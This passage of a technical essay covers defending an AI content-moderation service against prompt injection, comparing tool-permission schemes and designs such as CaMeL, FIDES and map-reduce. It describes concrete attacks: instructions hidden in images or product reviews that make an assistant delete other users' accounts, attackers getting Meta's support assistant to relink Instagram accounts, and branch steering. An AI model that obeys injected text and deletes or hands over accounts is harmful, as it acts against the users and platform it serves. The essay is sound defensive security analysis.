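The most permissive design gives the model a general administration tool that accepts any account number or username. If the model follows A's instruction, A can delete B's account or any other account whose username A knows. One successful injection may delete several accounts, because the model continues working after each tool call and the image can contain a list of usernames. Requiring internal account numbers instead of usernames adds little protection if the tool for reading posts returns the author's number. The credential determines which accounts can be deleted, so if it also covers staff accounts, A can delete the moderators' accounts.

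A narrower tool can act only on the account that posted the content under review. The software takes that account from the post's record when the run starts, and the model decides only whether to suspend or delete it. A's picture can still mention B, but the tool call has no field for an account name. If the model follows an instruction in the picture to delete B, the software deletes A's account instead.

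This protection can fail if the tool accepts a post number and looks up the author, because A can put the number of one of B's posts in the picture. The software would correctly identify B as the author and delete B's account. The platform therefore has to set both the post and the account before the model reads anything.

The narrower tool also fails to protect people when the review of their post includes the attacker's material. B might repost A's picture. Or, if the platform shows the model the replies to a post as context, A could reply to one of B's posts with a picture and then report that post to start a review. In both cases B is the author of the post under review, so the tool acts on B's account.

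A teaching exercise demonstrates this weakness with text. For its *Lab* on indirect prompt injection, the web security company PortSwigger built a deliberately vulnerable web shop with a chat assistant that can change a customer's email address and delete accounts. The student first asks the assistant, without logging in, to delete an account and gets an error. After registering and logging in, the student asks it to change an email address, and it does so without asking which account to change. This suggests that the assistant's tools act on the account of whoever is logged in.

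The student then tests whether product reviews influence the assistant. The student posts a false review saying that an umbrella is out of stock, and the assistant repeats the claim. Next, the student replaces the review with one containing text that imitates a customer's request to delete their account. When the student asks about the umbrella again, the assistant deletes the student's account. Finally, the student puts the same text in a review of a leather jacket that another customer, Carlos, often asks about. When Carlos asks about the jacket, the assistant deletes his account.

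The student never gave Carlos's name to the assistant, and the deletion tool could only act on the person in the chat. The assistant was using Carlos's own permissions, so the rule for the salary example would not have protected him. His account was deleted because his session included a stranger's text. However, the exercise used text, not an image, and PortSwigger built the shop to be attacked. PortSwigger warns students that the live model is unpredictable and that they may have to rephrase their prompts, so platforms can't get a usable success rate from the lab.

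The most restrictive design gives the model no account tool. The model can only label the post it is reviewing, and the service's credential doesn't cover account actions, so even a completely hijacked model can't delete an account. A can still get a violating post labelled "allowed", which matters far more to someone selling stolen cards than deleting B's account.

How much this design protects people depends on what happens to the label. If ordinary code suspends the author of every post labelled "violates rule 4", labelling has the same effect as the narrower tool, and a reposter can still lose their account. The labelling tool must also be limited to the post under review. Otherwise A could use a picture to make the model label B's latest post as a violation, and the code would suspend B.

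| Permission scheme | What A gains with A's own upload | What A gains if B's review includes A's picture |
|---|---|---|
| General tool, any account | Deletion of B or anyone else | The same |
| Tool limited to the author under review | Approval of a violating post, or A's own deletion | Deletion of B |
| Label only, no automatic penalty | Approval of a violating post | A wrong label on B's post |
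| Label only, automatic suspension | Approval of a violating post | Suspension of B |

The narrower schemes give the platform less flexibility. A model with a general tool can close a whole ring of fraudulent accounts after reading one post, while a model that can close only the account of the post's author has to review a post from each member. This weakens enforcement against organised fraud, but a platform can have another system or a member of staff act against the rest of the ring.

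### The Instagram takeovers

Meta's support assistant is a real example of a language model with account tools and too few restrictions. In March 2026, Meta promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds. It had also begun offering the assistant to some people who couldn't log in. These people are hard to help safely because they can't prove who they are by logging in.

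At the end of May, instructions for taking over Instagram accounts spread on Telegram. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video showed an attacker using a VPN to appear to be near the victim's home town. The attacker started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the victim's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which the attacker used to reset the password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes the request as a few plain sentences containing the victim's username and the attacker's address. The takeovers reported around that time included the accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force.

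The thefts had started well before then. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 affected people, with a breach date of April 17 and a discovery date of May 31, so attackers had about six weeks before Meta noticed. The real number of victims may be somewhat lower. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the company's count for that state an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' owners.

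According to the letter, the system should have compared the email address that the person supplied with the one on file and refused the request if they differed. Instead, it sent a password reset link to the new address without making this check. Meta wrote that the assistant itself "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path.

Sources disagree about whether the attack worked on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* claims that the attack bypassed it entirely. Meta's letter says that attackers could log in only if the owner had not enabled it, and the hackers who released the video also said that their method failed on protected accounts. The sources may partly disagree because some count resets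 and others count logins. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* notes that attackers could request a reset even for a protected account, but they would still need to log in. That difference doesn't explain the case of Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta. She said she lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication enabled, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*.

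Meta wrote that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the assistant, removed the faulty code path and cancelled the reset links it had generated. It also made the owners of affected accounts verify themselves before logging in again. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other services. Android Authority reported further takeovers after Meta had declared the issue resolved. It also reported unconfirmed claims by hackers that Meta had only removed a button and left the underlying system reachable.

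### Prompt injection or a missing check

Many reports called the takeovers prompt injection, including The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta’s own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026). Security experts who spoke to Reuters used the same term, according to Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). The Decoder also used it, but added that a password reset should have required a fixed check, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address.

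Willison (2026) thought that the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a system that could hand over an account in one step. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift similarly told Reuters that the attack was a case of "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

The missing check explains the thefts better. Meta built this assistant to help people reset their passwords, and the attackers used its chat window to request a reset while lying about who they were. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have processed this as an ordinary customer request. A web form connected to the same faulty code would also have sent the link. Comparing the two addresses would have stopped the attack regardless of the assistant's output.

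The attack could still count as prompt injection, because Meta has not published the assistant's instructions. If they told it to send links only to the address on file, the attackers got it to ignore its operator. The claim that the tool worked properly also comes from Meta, which has an interest in promoting it, although Meta's admission that an email check was missing is unflattering. The Decoder mentions another method, in which attackers reportedly persuaded the assistant to enter a supposed development mode. That would be a much clearer case of prompt injection, but the report relies on a security blog, and Meta's letter doesn't mention the method.

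Under either reading, the assistant was a confused deputy. Attackers who had no permission to reset a stranger's password asked the assistant to do it, and the assistant used its own permission. The rule from the salary example would have prevented this, because a person who hasn't proved ownership of an account has no permission to change it.

The attackers typed their requests, so the takeovers are not evidence that an image can cause someone to lose an account on a real platform. Trail of Bits showed that text in an image can trigger a real tool call, but its target was a calendar in a demonstration. The takeovers do show how long misuse of an account tool can go unnoticed at a company with Meta's resources. Meta had announced in March that its enforcement AI could spot a takeover by combining signs such as a new location and a changed password. The attackers would have hidden the new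 location by using a VPN near the victim's home.

Meta's check is also much easier to write than the one a moderation service needs. Instagram already stores each account owner's email address, so a few lines of code can compare it with the one in a request. A moderation service can similarly check that a penalty targets the right account, because it stores the author of every post. But it has no stored record of whether a photograph breaks rule 4. It has to get that answer from the model, and instructions in the attacker's picture may have changed the model's output.

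## Separating the reading of images from the power to act

A moderation service has to ask a model whether an image breaks a rule, but it can limit which actions the answer can trigger. Several designs assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model that reads the image, so they give that model no tools and use ordinary code to decide what happens to its output. The protection is the same whether the attacker used large print, faint letters, text that appears after resizing, or altered pixels.

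### One model reads, another acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller. The privileged model receives the user's requests but no untrusted content, and it can call tools. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that runs both models, carries out the tool calls, and stores the results under names such as VAR1.

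If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model calls the tool that fetches the email. The controller stores the text as VAR1 and gives the model only that name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as VAR2.
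4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

An email that contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox can ruin the summary, but it can't cause any deletions because the model with the deletion tool reads neither the email nor the summary.

Willison allowed one exception to this separation. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is exactly one of them and then pass it on. Moderation verdicts can be limited to such a set.

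He still called his solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model defeats the protection. The pattern also treats whatever the user types as trusted. But on a moderated platform, the trusted party is the platform, so the quarantined model should handle everything the uploader supplies.

### When the reading model supplies the address

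*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in Willison's pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's email address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model must extract the address from the notes. An instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

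A moderation service would have the same flaw if a privileged model planned to "suspend the account responsible for this post" and the quarantined model identified the account. A photograph posted by user A could put user B's username into that step, even though it couldn't add a step to the plan.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced a defense called CaMeL. Before any model reads untrusted content, a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and tags each value with its source. An address extracted from meeting notes inherits the notes' tag, so the interpreter can identify it as coming from untrusted text.

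Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. In the email example, the policy might allow a message to a known address and require the user's approval for any other. The attacker's address would fail this check even though sending an email was part of the plan.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms the difference with computer-checked proofs about simplified agents. In the version without tags, an injection made the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, and the plan then sent that reply. In the version with tags, the interpreter blocked the reply regardless of what the quarantined model did.

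In the passages Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper claims that the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark" but denies that it fully solves prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests start accepting all of them. Writing and maintaining policies is less work for a moderation service, which needs only a few because it performs the same few actions all day.

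The CaMeL paper also notes that the quarantined model can be small and cheap to run, because extracting an address is easier than writing a plan. This saving probably doesn't carry over to moderation, where reading the picture is the hard part.

### Labels for trusted and untrusted data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, also tracks where data came from. It differs from CaMeL in that the planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. A combination of several pieces is trusted only if every piece is. For a tool call with n arguments, the label is

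ℓ(call) = ℓ(choice of tool) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument n)

where ⊔ gives U if anything it joins is U. Under the basic policy, the software carries out a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, only if ℓ(call) = T.

If the planning model read an untrusted email directly, everything it did afterwards would be untrusted. FIDES therefore hides such data in variables, as in Willison's pattern. When the next step depends on the email's contents, the planning model can query a quarantined model and restrict the type of answer it returns. Costa and colleagues rank these types by how much information they can carry: at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer, at most log₂ k bits for a choice among k options, and no limit for free text. A policy may then allow a yes-or-no answer in a consequential tool call even though it came from untrusted data.

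Without this exception, the basic policy would block every penalty, because every moderation verdict comes from an untrusted picture. Costa and colleagues justify the exception by arguing that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. That is true, but a single yes is enough to suspend someone if the question is whether to suspend them. A short list of answers limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but the platform still has to make sure it can tolerate each of them.

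The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, and the number of successful injections after the researchers removed cases the benchmark misjudged.

| System | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
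| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

FIDES with policy checks completed an average of 50% of the tasks across the four areas, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. An ordinary agent with the checks completed 42%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage of FIDES over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

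The zeros in the last column come from a fixed attack, the kind of test that proved misleading for filters. They are more convincing here because the checks depend on labels and would give the same result for a differently worded injection. However, the tested version of FIDES did not restrict the type of the quarantined model's answers, so the table doesn't measure the feature most important for moderation. Costa and colleagues note that the extra model calls take time and use more tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for, but they did not measure how much.

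### Designs that work with pictures of a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL and FIDES, which were built for text, to agents that operate a computer from screenshots. A planning model that never sees the screen writes a complete plan with branches for anticipated situations. While the plan runs, a quarantined vision-language model answers questions about the screenshots, such as whether a login page is open. Ordinary code uses the answers to choose between the branches.

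The researchers tested this on OSWorld, a set of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the vision model, the CaMeL version kept up to 57% of the unprotected agent's performance, but only when it could try up to five plans per task and a task counted as solved if any of them worked. With a single plan, it solved 28.4% of the same 109 tasks.

The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it resent the whole history to the planning model at every step. The extra tokens come from unpredictable work, for which the average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches. A plan for judging a post might contain one model call and one table lookup.

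An attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the vision model returned the advertisement's position and the agent clicked on it. Adding a second vision model to check the answer didn't reliably help, because pixel changes in the advertisement could make both models answer wrongly. The researchers left out CaMeL's policies, which are hard to apply to a click because its effect depends on what is under the pointer. A moderation service can check a command such as "Suspend account 4182" because its meaning is fixed.

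Two systems for web browsing show that restricting the format of an answer doesn't stop every attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that hides reviews, images and other user content from the acting model. A quarantined model reads only the element it is asked about and returns one of five types of structured data. When Zverev, Kim and colleagues tested the system in *SPIDES* (2026), 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks succeeded. The quarantined model could return a whole number or an item from a list, and the acting model used that value without checking where it had come from.

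SPIDES keeps the untrusted label on such values, and it blocked every attack in the test. It completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, but needed an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task. The test assumed that the person giving approval always recognises an unsafe request. SPIDES works from a text description of the page, so the test doesn't show how well labels would work on screenshots.

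In their attacks, Zverev and colleagues let the attacker choose the output of any model that had received untrusted content, rather than looking for injections that worked on a particular model. A platform can test its moderation service in the same way, without making any attack images, by replacing the model with a small program that returns whatever output would do the most damage.

### Patterns for agents with a narrow job

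CaMeL and FIDES are complicated partly because a general assistant has to handle requests nobody foresaw. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs and making it impossible for untrusted input, once an agent has read it, to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to do this.

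| Pattern | Restriction | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if the text is in those results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Change the answer about its own document |
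| Dual model | The model with tools handles untrusted data only through variables | Change the value of a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before anything processes the untrusted data | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

Fixing the plan in advance offers little protection if the planned tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose plan is limited to commands for searching and moving files. An injection can still make it search for confidential files and move them to a public folder. Similarly, a moderation model whose fixed plan is to read a post and then suspend an account could still suspend the wrong account.

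The map-reduce pattern fits moderation best. In the paper's example, an assistant looks for this month's invoices among many files by starting a separate model for each file, and each model returns only whether its file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by submitting a real one, and the file can't affect the result for any other file. The paper also recommends map-reduce and the dual-model pattern for screening job applications, where a model also evaluates documents submitted by strangers.

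Moderation is simpler than the invoice example in that it doesn't need a privileged model. A general assistant needs one to plan each task because its users ask for different things, but a moderation service does the same thing with every post, so a programmer can write the plan once. The service then consists of one quarantined model and ordinary code, with no privileged model for an injection to reach.

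### The image service rebuilt

Suppose the image service has twelve rules. Its developers take away the moderation model's four tools and give it a list of fourteen permitted answers: "allowed", "violates rule 1" to "violates rule 12", and "unsure". The service then handles each upload as follows:

1. When a user uploads a post, the software stores it with the account number from the login session.
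2. A program sends the rules and this one post to the model. The program has no credential for the account database.
3. The program compares the model's answer with the list. It treats any other output as "unsure", which sends the post to a member of staff.
4. A second program receives the post's number from the first program and the verdict from the list. It looks up the author in the database.
5. The second program finds the permitted action in a table that the staff wrote. For a first violation of rule 4, the table might say to hide the post, and for a third, to suspend the author.
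6. The second program carries out that action, using a credential that permits only the actions in the table.

In symbols, for a post p with author a(p),

v = M(rules, p), with v ∈ L

action = T(v, h(a(p))), applied to a(p)

M is the model, L is the list of fourteen answers, T is the table, and h is the author's record of past violations. The picture can influence v, but a(p) comes from the database, so the action applies to the account that uploaded the post, whatever M returns.

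A now uploads the beach photograph with the request to delete B's account, and the model follows it. There are only a few things it can do:

- It may write a call to the deletion tool with B's username. No software is waiting for tool calls, so this is just text. It isn't on the list, and the program sends the photograph to a member of staff.
- It may write "delete user B" or an explanation of why B deserves it. The program rejects this for the same reason.
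- It may return "allowed". The photograph stays online, as it would have without the request.
- It may return "violates rule 4". The second program looks up the author, finds A, and applies the table to A's account.

The attack therefore stops at step 3 or turns against A at step 4. B's username never gets past the first program, because none of the fourteen answers contains it. The result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections, so the platform can switch to a new model without repeating this part of the analysis. The platform can test all fourteen answers in a few minutes.

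The code determines which account is penalized, but the verdict can still be wrong, so A may get a violating post approved or get B punished for reposting A's picture.

Many providers can also force a model to produce only answers from a list, a technique called constrained decoding. The program should still check the answer, since the check takes very little computation. One drawback of constrained decoding is that a model that can't write "delete user B" will return one of the fourteen answers instead, so the platform loses a clear sign of an attack.

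The rebuilt service may even cost less than the original, because it needs one model call per post instead of several.

### How small changes undo the design

Developers often want the model to give a reason for its verdict, because a reason helps staff check decisions, and working through the rules before answering can make the verdict more accurate. This becomes dangerous when the software passes the reason to another model, such as one that chooses the penalty or answers appeals. A's photograph can make the first model write a "reason" containing an instruction to delete B's account. If the second model has a deletion tool, separating the two models no longer prevents the attack.

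Willison warned about this kind of chaining in 2023, because one model's output can carry an injection to the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines injections that cross from one agent to another, including those an attacker has stored in a database. A moderation service can let its model write reasoning of any length, provided the software forwards only the verdict. If a later model needs the reason, the first can choose a reason code from a second fixed list. Staff can read the full text, but the software should treat it as untrusted, like the image.

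Sending the model's reason to the uploader creates a different risk. If the prompt also contains the name of the person who reported the post, an injection could make the model include that name in the reason, as with the private notes in the proofs. Sending a standard notice for each rule instead avoids this.

Judging several users' posts in one call also breaks the separation. A platform might do this to save money, because it then sends the rules once for twenty posts instead of twenty times. But A's photograph can make the model return "violates rule 4" for the post below it. If B uploaded that post, the service suspends B. Every check still passes, because the verdict is on the fixed list and the code looks up the author correctly. A doesn't normally choose whose posts share a call, but if A uploads often enough just after B, their posts will sometimes share one.

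Batching posts by author is much safer, because an instruction in one of an author's pictures can then affect only the verdicts on that author's other posts. The exception is again a picture that the author got from someone else.

A memory shared between cases has the same effect as a shared call, but the effect is delayed. Some agents write notes for themselves, such as "accounts that use this logo usually sell stolen cards", and read them in later cases. A's photograph could make the model write a note accusing B. When B posts something days later, the model reads the note along with the post. By then A has deleted the photograph, and an investigator who looks only at B's post will find nothing wrong with it.

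The software should therefore start every call without notes from earlier ones. It can still supply facts it recorded itself, such as the number of previous violations. Staff can also add useful past cases to the prompt after checking them. Training the next model on the current one's verdicts also carries information over from earlier calls, though more slowly, so verdicts altered by an injection could affect the new model too.

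The easiest mistake is to copy an account number from the model's output. A developer might include the author's number in the prompt and ask the model to return it with the verdict, so that the next program gets everything in one record. The software can check that the value is a number and that the account exists, but B's number passes both checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of CaMeL in which an address that the quarantined model extracts from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label when the program puts it into a new message. The software should treat an account number from the moderation model the same way.

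Labels would help even a simple service here. A developer who adds such a field two years later may not know why the original code looked up the author in the database. If the software labels everything from the model as untrusted except the checked verdict, the new field causes an error the first time the code tries to use it, instead of working normally until someone attacks it.

### Posts that need their context

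The rebuilt service loses information that moderators often need. "See you at your place tonight" is a friendly reply to a dinner invitation but may be a threat under a stranger's post about living alone. A model that reads one post per call can't tell the two apart. If the software adds the rest of the thread, everyone who wrote in it can influence the verdict.

One remedy is to apply map-reduce to the thread. The model reads each of the other posts in a separate call and assigns it a description from a fixed list, such as "invitation", "argument" or "personal information". The software adds only these descriptions to the prompt for the reply. Another user can still affect the verdict by getting a misleading description, but can't give the model an instruction. This method requires several more model calls and loses anything the list doesn't cover, including most irony.

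Alternatively, the model can read the whole thread and the software can restrict what the verdict may cause. Costa and colleagues describe a version of their labels that is well suited to this. Instead of T or U, each piece of data carries the set of people who could have written it, and combining two pieces combines the sets. A platform could write W(v) for everyone whose material was in the prompt that produced verdict v, and permit an automatic penalty against user u only if

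W(v) ⊆ {platform, u}

When the model judges B's reply on its own, W(v) contains only the platform and B, so the service can suspend B automatically. If the prompt also contains a picture A posted in the thread, W(v) includes A, and the service can hide the reply or pass the case to staff but can't suspend B automatically.

The rule depends on the platform's records of where a picture came from. If B uses a repost button, the software records that the picture came from A. If B saves the picture and uploads it again, the platform must use hash matching to trace it to A. If A spread the picture on another website, the platform has no record of A and will treat B as its only author.

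### Investigating a network of accounts

Investigations suffer more from the separation, because the rebuilt service can't follow a lead from one post to other accounts.

A platform can recover part of this ability with a plan in the style of CaMeL. Suppose a staff investigator asks for all accounts that share a phone number with a known fraudster and advertise stolen cards. A privileged model, which sees only this request, writes a program that looks up the accounts by phone number in the database. For each account separately, the program then has a quarantined model answer whether the posts advertise stolen cards. A member of the group can get a false "no" for their own account, but can't add B to the results, because B has a different phone number.

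This works when the investigator knows what to look for, but human investigators often find the best lead in the material itself, such as a username written on a photographed card. A quarantined model can extract that username, and the software can search for it. But an attacker could write another user's username on the card to make that user look like a member of the group. The search results are untrusted, so the software should give them to the investigator as leads without penalising anyone.

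Newer systems try to make such restrictions less rigid. According to *APPA* (2026), a successor to FIDES called Prudentia shows the planning model the labels and policies, and lets it choose whether to accept a piece of untrusted data or ask a person. If an investigation relied on a username from a photograph, asking a person would be safer than letting the model accept it, because it could be the username that A wanted the model to find.

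## Which integrity properties can be guaranteed

The rebuilt image service can guarantee that reviewing user A's upload will never delete user B's account, but not that the model will judge B's own posts correctly. This service's definition of integrity covers both, so the requirement has to be split before anyone can say which parts hold.

### Noninterference

The strictest formal version of integrity is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It means that one part of a system has no influence at all on another. For a moderation service, it would require that

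S(R, x) = S(R, x′) for all images x and x′

S is the list of privileged actions the service takes, such as suspensions and deletions. R is everything the platform supplies, including the rules and the uploader's record. If the model's answers are partly random, the two sides are probability distributions. Under this property, the account database would receive the same commands whatever picture A uploaded.

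No useful moderator can satisfy this formula. Let x be a photograph of a dog on a beach and x′ an advertisement for stolen bank cards. Under the rules, the moderator should take no action on x and suspend the account that posted x′, but the formula requires the same response to both. A service satisfies the formula if it never acts on any account or if it suspends every account.

Designers of other agents have the same problem. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times. The user set up the assistant to do this, but it violates noninterference for secrets because strangers learn something about the user's calendar.

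Noninterference is still the right requirement for everyone except the uploader. Let S₋ₐ be the list of actions on accounts other than the uploader's account a. Then the service should satisfy

S₋ₐ(R, x) = S₋ₐ(R, x′) for all images x and x′

because no rule penalises B for a picture that A posted. The original image service fails this test. With the request in the sand, the list contains the deletion of B's account, and without the request the list is empty. In the rebuilt service, the list is empty for every picture.

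### Endorsement

The uploader's own account needs a weaker requirement that lets the picture influence a penalty in a controlled way. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba proposed assigning integrity levels to programs and data and preventing information from flowing from a lower level to a higher one. In one version of his policy, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data. Current systems for AI agents attach such levels to data as labels, a method that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work.

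The UK's NCSC recommends a rule much like Biba's for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C suggests that a model processing someone's material should have only that person's privileges. Followed strictly, this rule would prevent all automatic enforcement, because uploaders have no power to impose penalties.

Endorsement is the deliberate exception, in which a program explicitly relabels untrusted data as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents a small programming language for agents with a command for doing this. In one example, an isolated model reads an email and picks a category for it. The program checks that the category belongs to a fixed set, endorses it, and uses it as the subject line of a reply. The sender can influence which category the model picks but can't write a subject line of their own.

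The rebuilt image service endorses the verdict when its program accepts one of the fourteen permitted answers, which carry at most log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits. A formal proof of integrity stops at this endorsement. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves that endorsing data can't cause secrets to leak, but it doesn't guarantee the integrity of the endorsed value, because endorsing a value means choosing to trust it without that guarantee. The uploader may have influenced the answer, so the platform needs some other reason to think it is right.

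### Three requirements

The integrity requirement can now be divided into three:

- **Right account:** a picture can affect only the account that posted it.
- **Permitted action:** only actions in the table that the staff wrote can occur.
- **Correct verdict:** the verdict is the one the rules call for.

Ordinary code can enforce the right account and the permitted action together. In the notation used for the rebuilt service, L is the list of answers, T is the table, and h(a) is the uploader's record of violations. For every image x,

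S(R, x) ∈ { T(v, h(a)) applied to a : v ∈ L }

Whatever the image contains and whatever the model does with it, the outcome is one of at most fourteen that the platform can list in advance. The platform can also work out the worst outcome for each user before they post anything. This might be a hidden post for a user with a clean record and a suspension for a user with two violations.

The guarantee depends on the code around the model and the records that the code uses:

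- The stored author must be correct. Someone who logs in with B's stolen password posts as B.
- No other program may pass the consequences on to other people. Suppose the platform automatically bans the fingerprints of violating pictures. A could then upload a popular picture with a small instruction to return "violates rule 4", and the fingerprint might match everyone else's copies.
- The limit applies to one verdict at a time. Several wrong verdicts can fill a user's record until the table calls for a suspension.
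- The code must work as its designers intended. Meta's account recovery system was supposed to compare two email addresses and didn't.

Even security specialists get such code wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a leak in the interpreter of CaMeL, which labels data by source. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. Suppose a variable starts out as "rich" and the program changes it only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable is neither changed nor labeled secret, but its value still reveals that the balance is high.

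*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also calls Python, which CaMeL's plans are based on, a poor foundation for strong guarantees and recommends a purpose-built language. Guarantees are easier to establish for a moderation service than for CaMeL because the service's plan never changes. An engineer can read the few lines of code that look up the author and the table, and test every combination of answer and violation count.

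### What a wrong verdict can still do

Suppose a user posts an advertisement for stolen bank cards and writes on the picture that it belongs to a bank's fraud-awareness campaign. The text leads the model to return "allowed". This is one of the permitted answers, and the table of actions prescribes none for it, so the advertisement stays online. The system has met the requirements to act only on the right account and to take only permitted actions, and the log looks the same as it would for a harmless picture.

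An attack doesn't have to give the model an instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions may find nothing. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, and only one version claimed some authority, for example that company policy had already authorised the recipient's assistant to reply. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

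Code can limit what an attacker gains from a false "allowed". If the picture's fingerprint matches a banned image, the service should act on the match regardless of the model's verdict. In general, it can treat a post as violating if either the model or another check finds a violation:

violation = m OR k

An injection can change the model's finding from true to false, but it can't change the finding of the older checks. This guarantees that adding the model never weakens those checks, but it doesn't protect against a new advertisement that only the model could have caught.

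The other remaining attack gets an innocent reposter punished. A hides an instruction in a picture telling the model to return "violates rule 4", and B reposts the picture. If the model follows the instruction, the service hides B's post and adds a violation to B's record. If this happens with two more of A's pictures, B's penalty under the table is suspension.

The previous section's rule prevents automatic penalties when someone else's material influenced the verdict, but it stops this attack only if the platform knows the picture came from A. The platform can also count verdicts on copies of the same picture as one violation, so that A needs B to post three different pictures rather than the same one three times.

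These measures make the attack harder but don't rule it out. If a platform wants to guarantee that no picture can get a reposter suspended by manipulating the model, it has to stop suspending accounts automatically based only on the model's verdict. It could still automatically suspend accounts for behavior that code can check, such as posting a thousand times an hour. But it would react more slowly to new kinds of abuse, which are the main reason to use a language model.

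### Why the correct verdict resists proof

Proving that a program is correct requires an exact statement of what it should do. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu et al., 2026) compares agents with compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. It cites CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. Such a proof is possible because programming languages, unlike a rule such as "do not threaten other users", can be defined exactly. Two experienced moderators may disagree about whether a post breaks that rule without either making a logical error.

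Qu and colleagues propose a property that doesn't require a complete definition of the right answer. They call it judgment integrity:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

J is the model's decision, q is the task, d is the untrusted material, and δ is anything added to the material that doesn't change the right answer. For example, a claim in a scientific paper that it is the best work in its field shouldn't improve its review. In moderation, d might be an advertisement for stolen cards and δ a line of text telling the model to allow it. The verdict has to be the same with and without that line.

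This property is weaker than a guarantee of correct verdicts, since a model that allows everything satisfies the equation. Someone must also decide which additions are irrelevant. "Allow this post" is irrelevant when added to an advertisement for stolen cards, but "delete user B" added to a beach photograph may break a rule against harassment, and deciding whether it does is itself a moderation decision.

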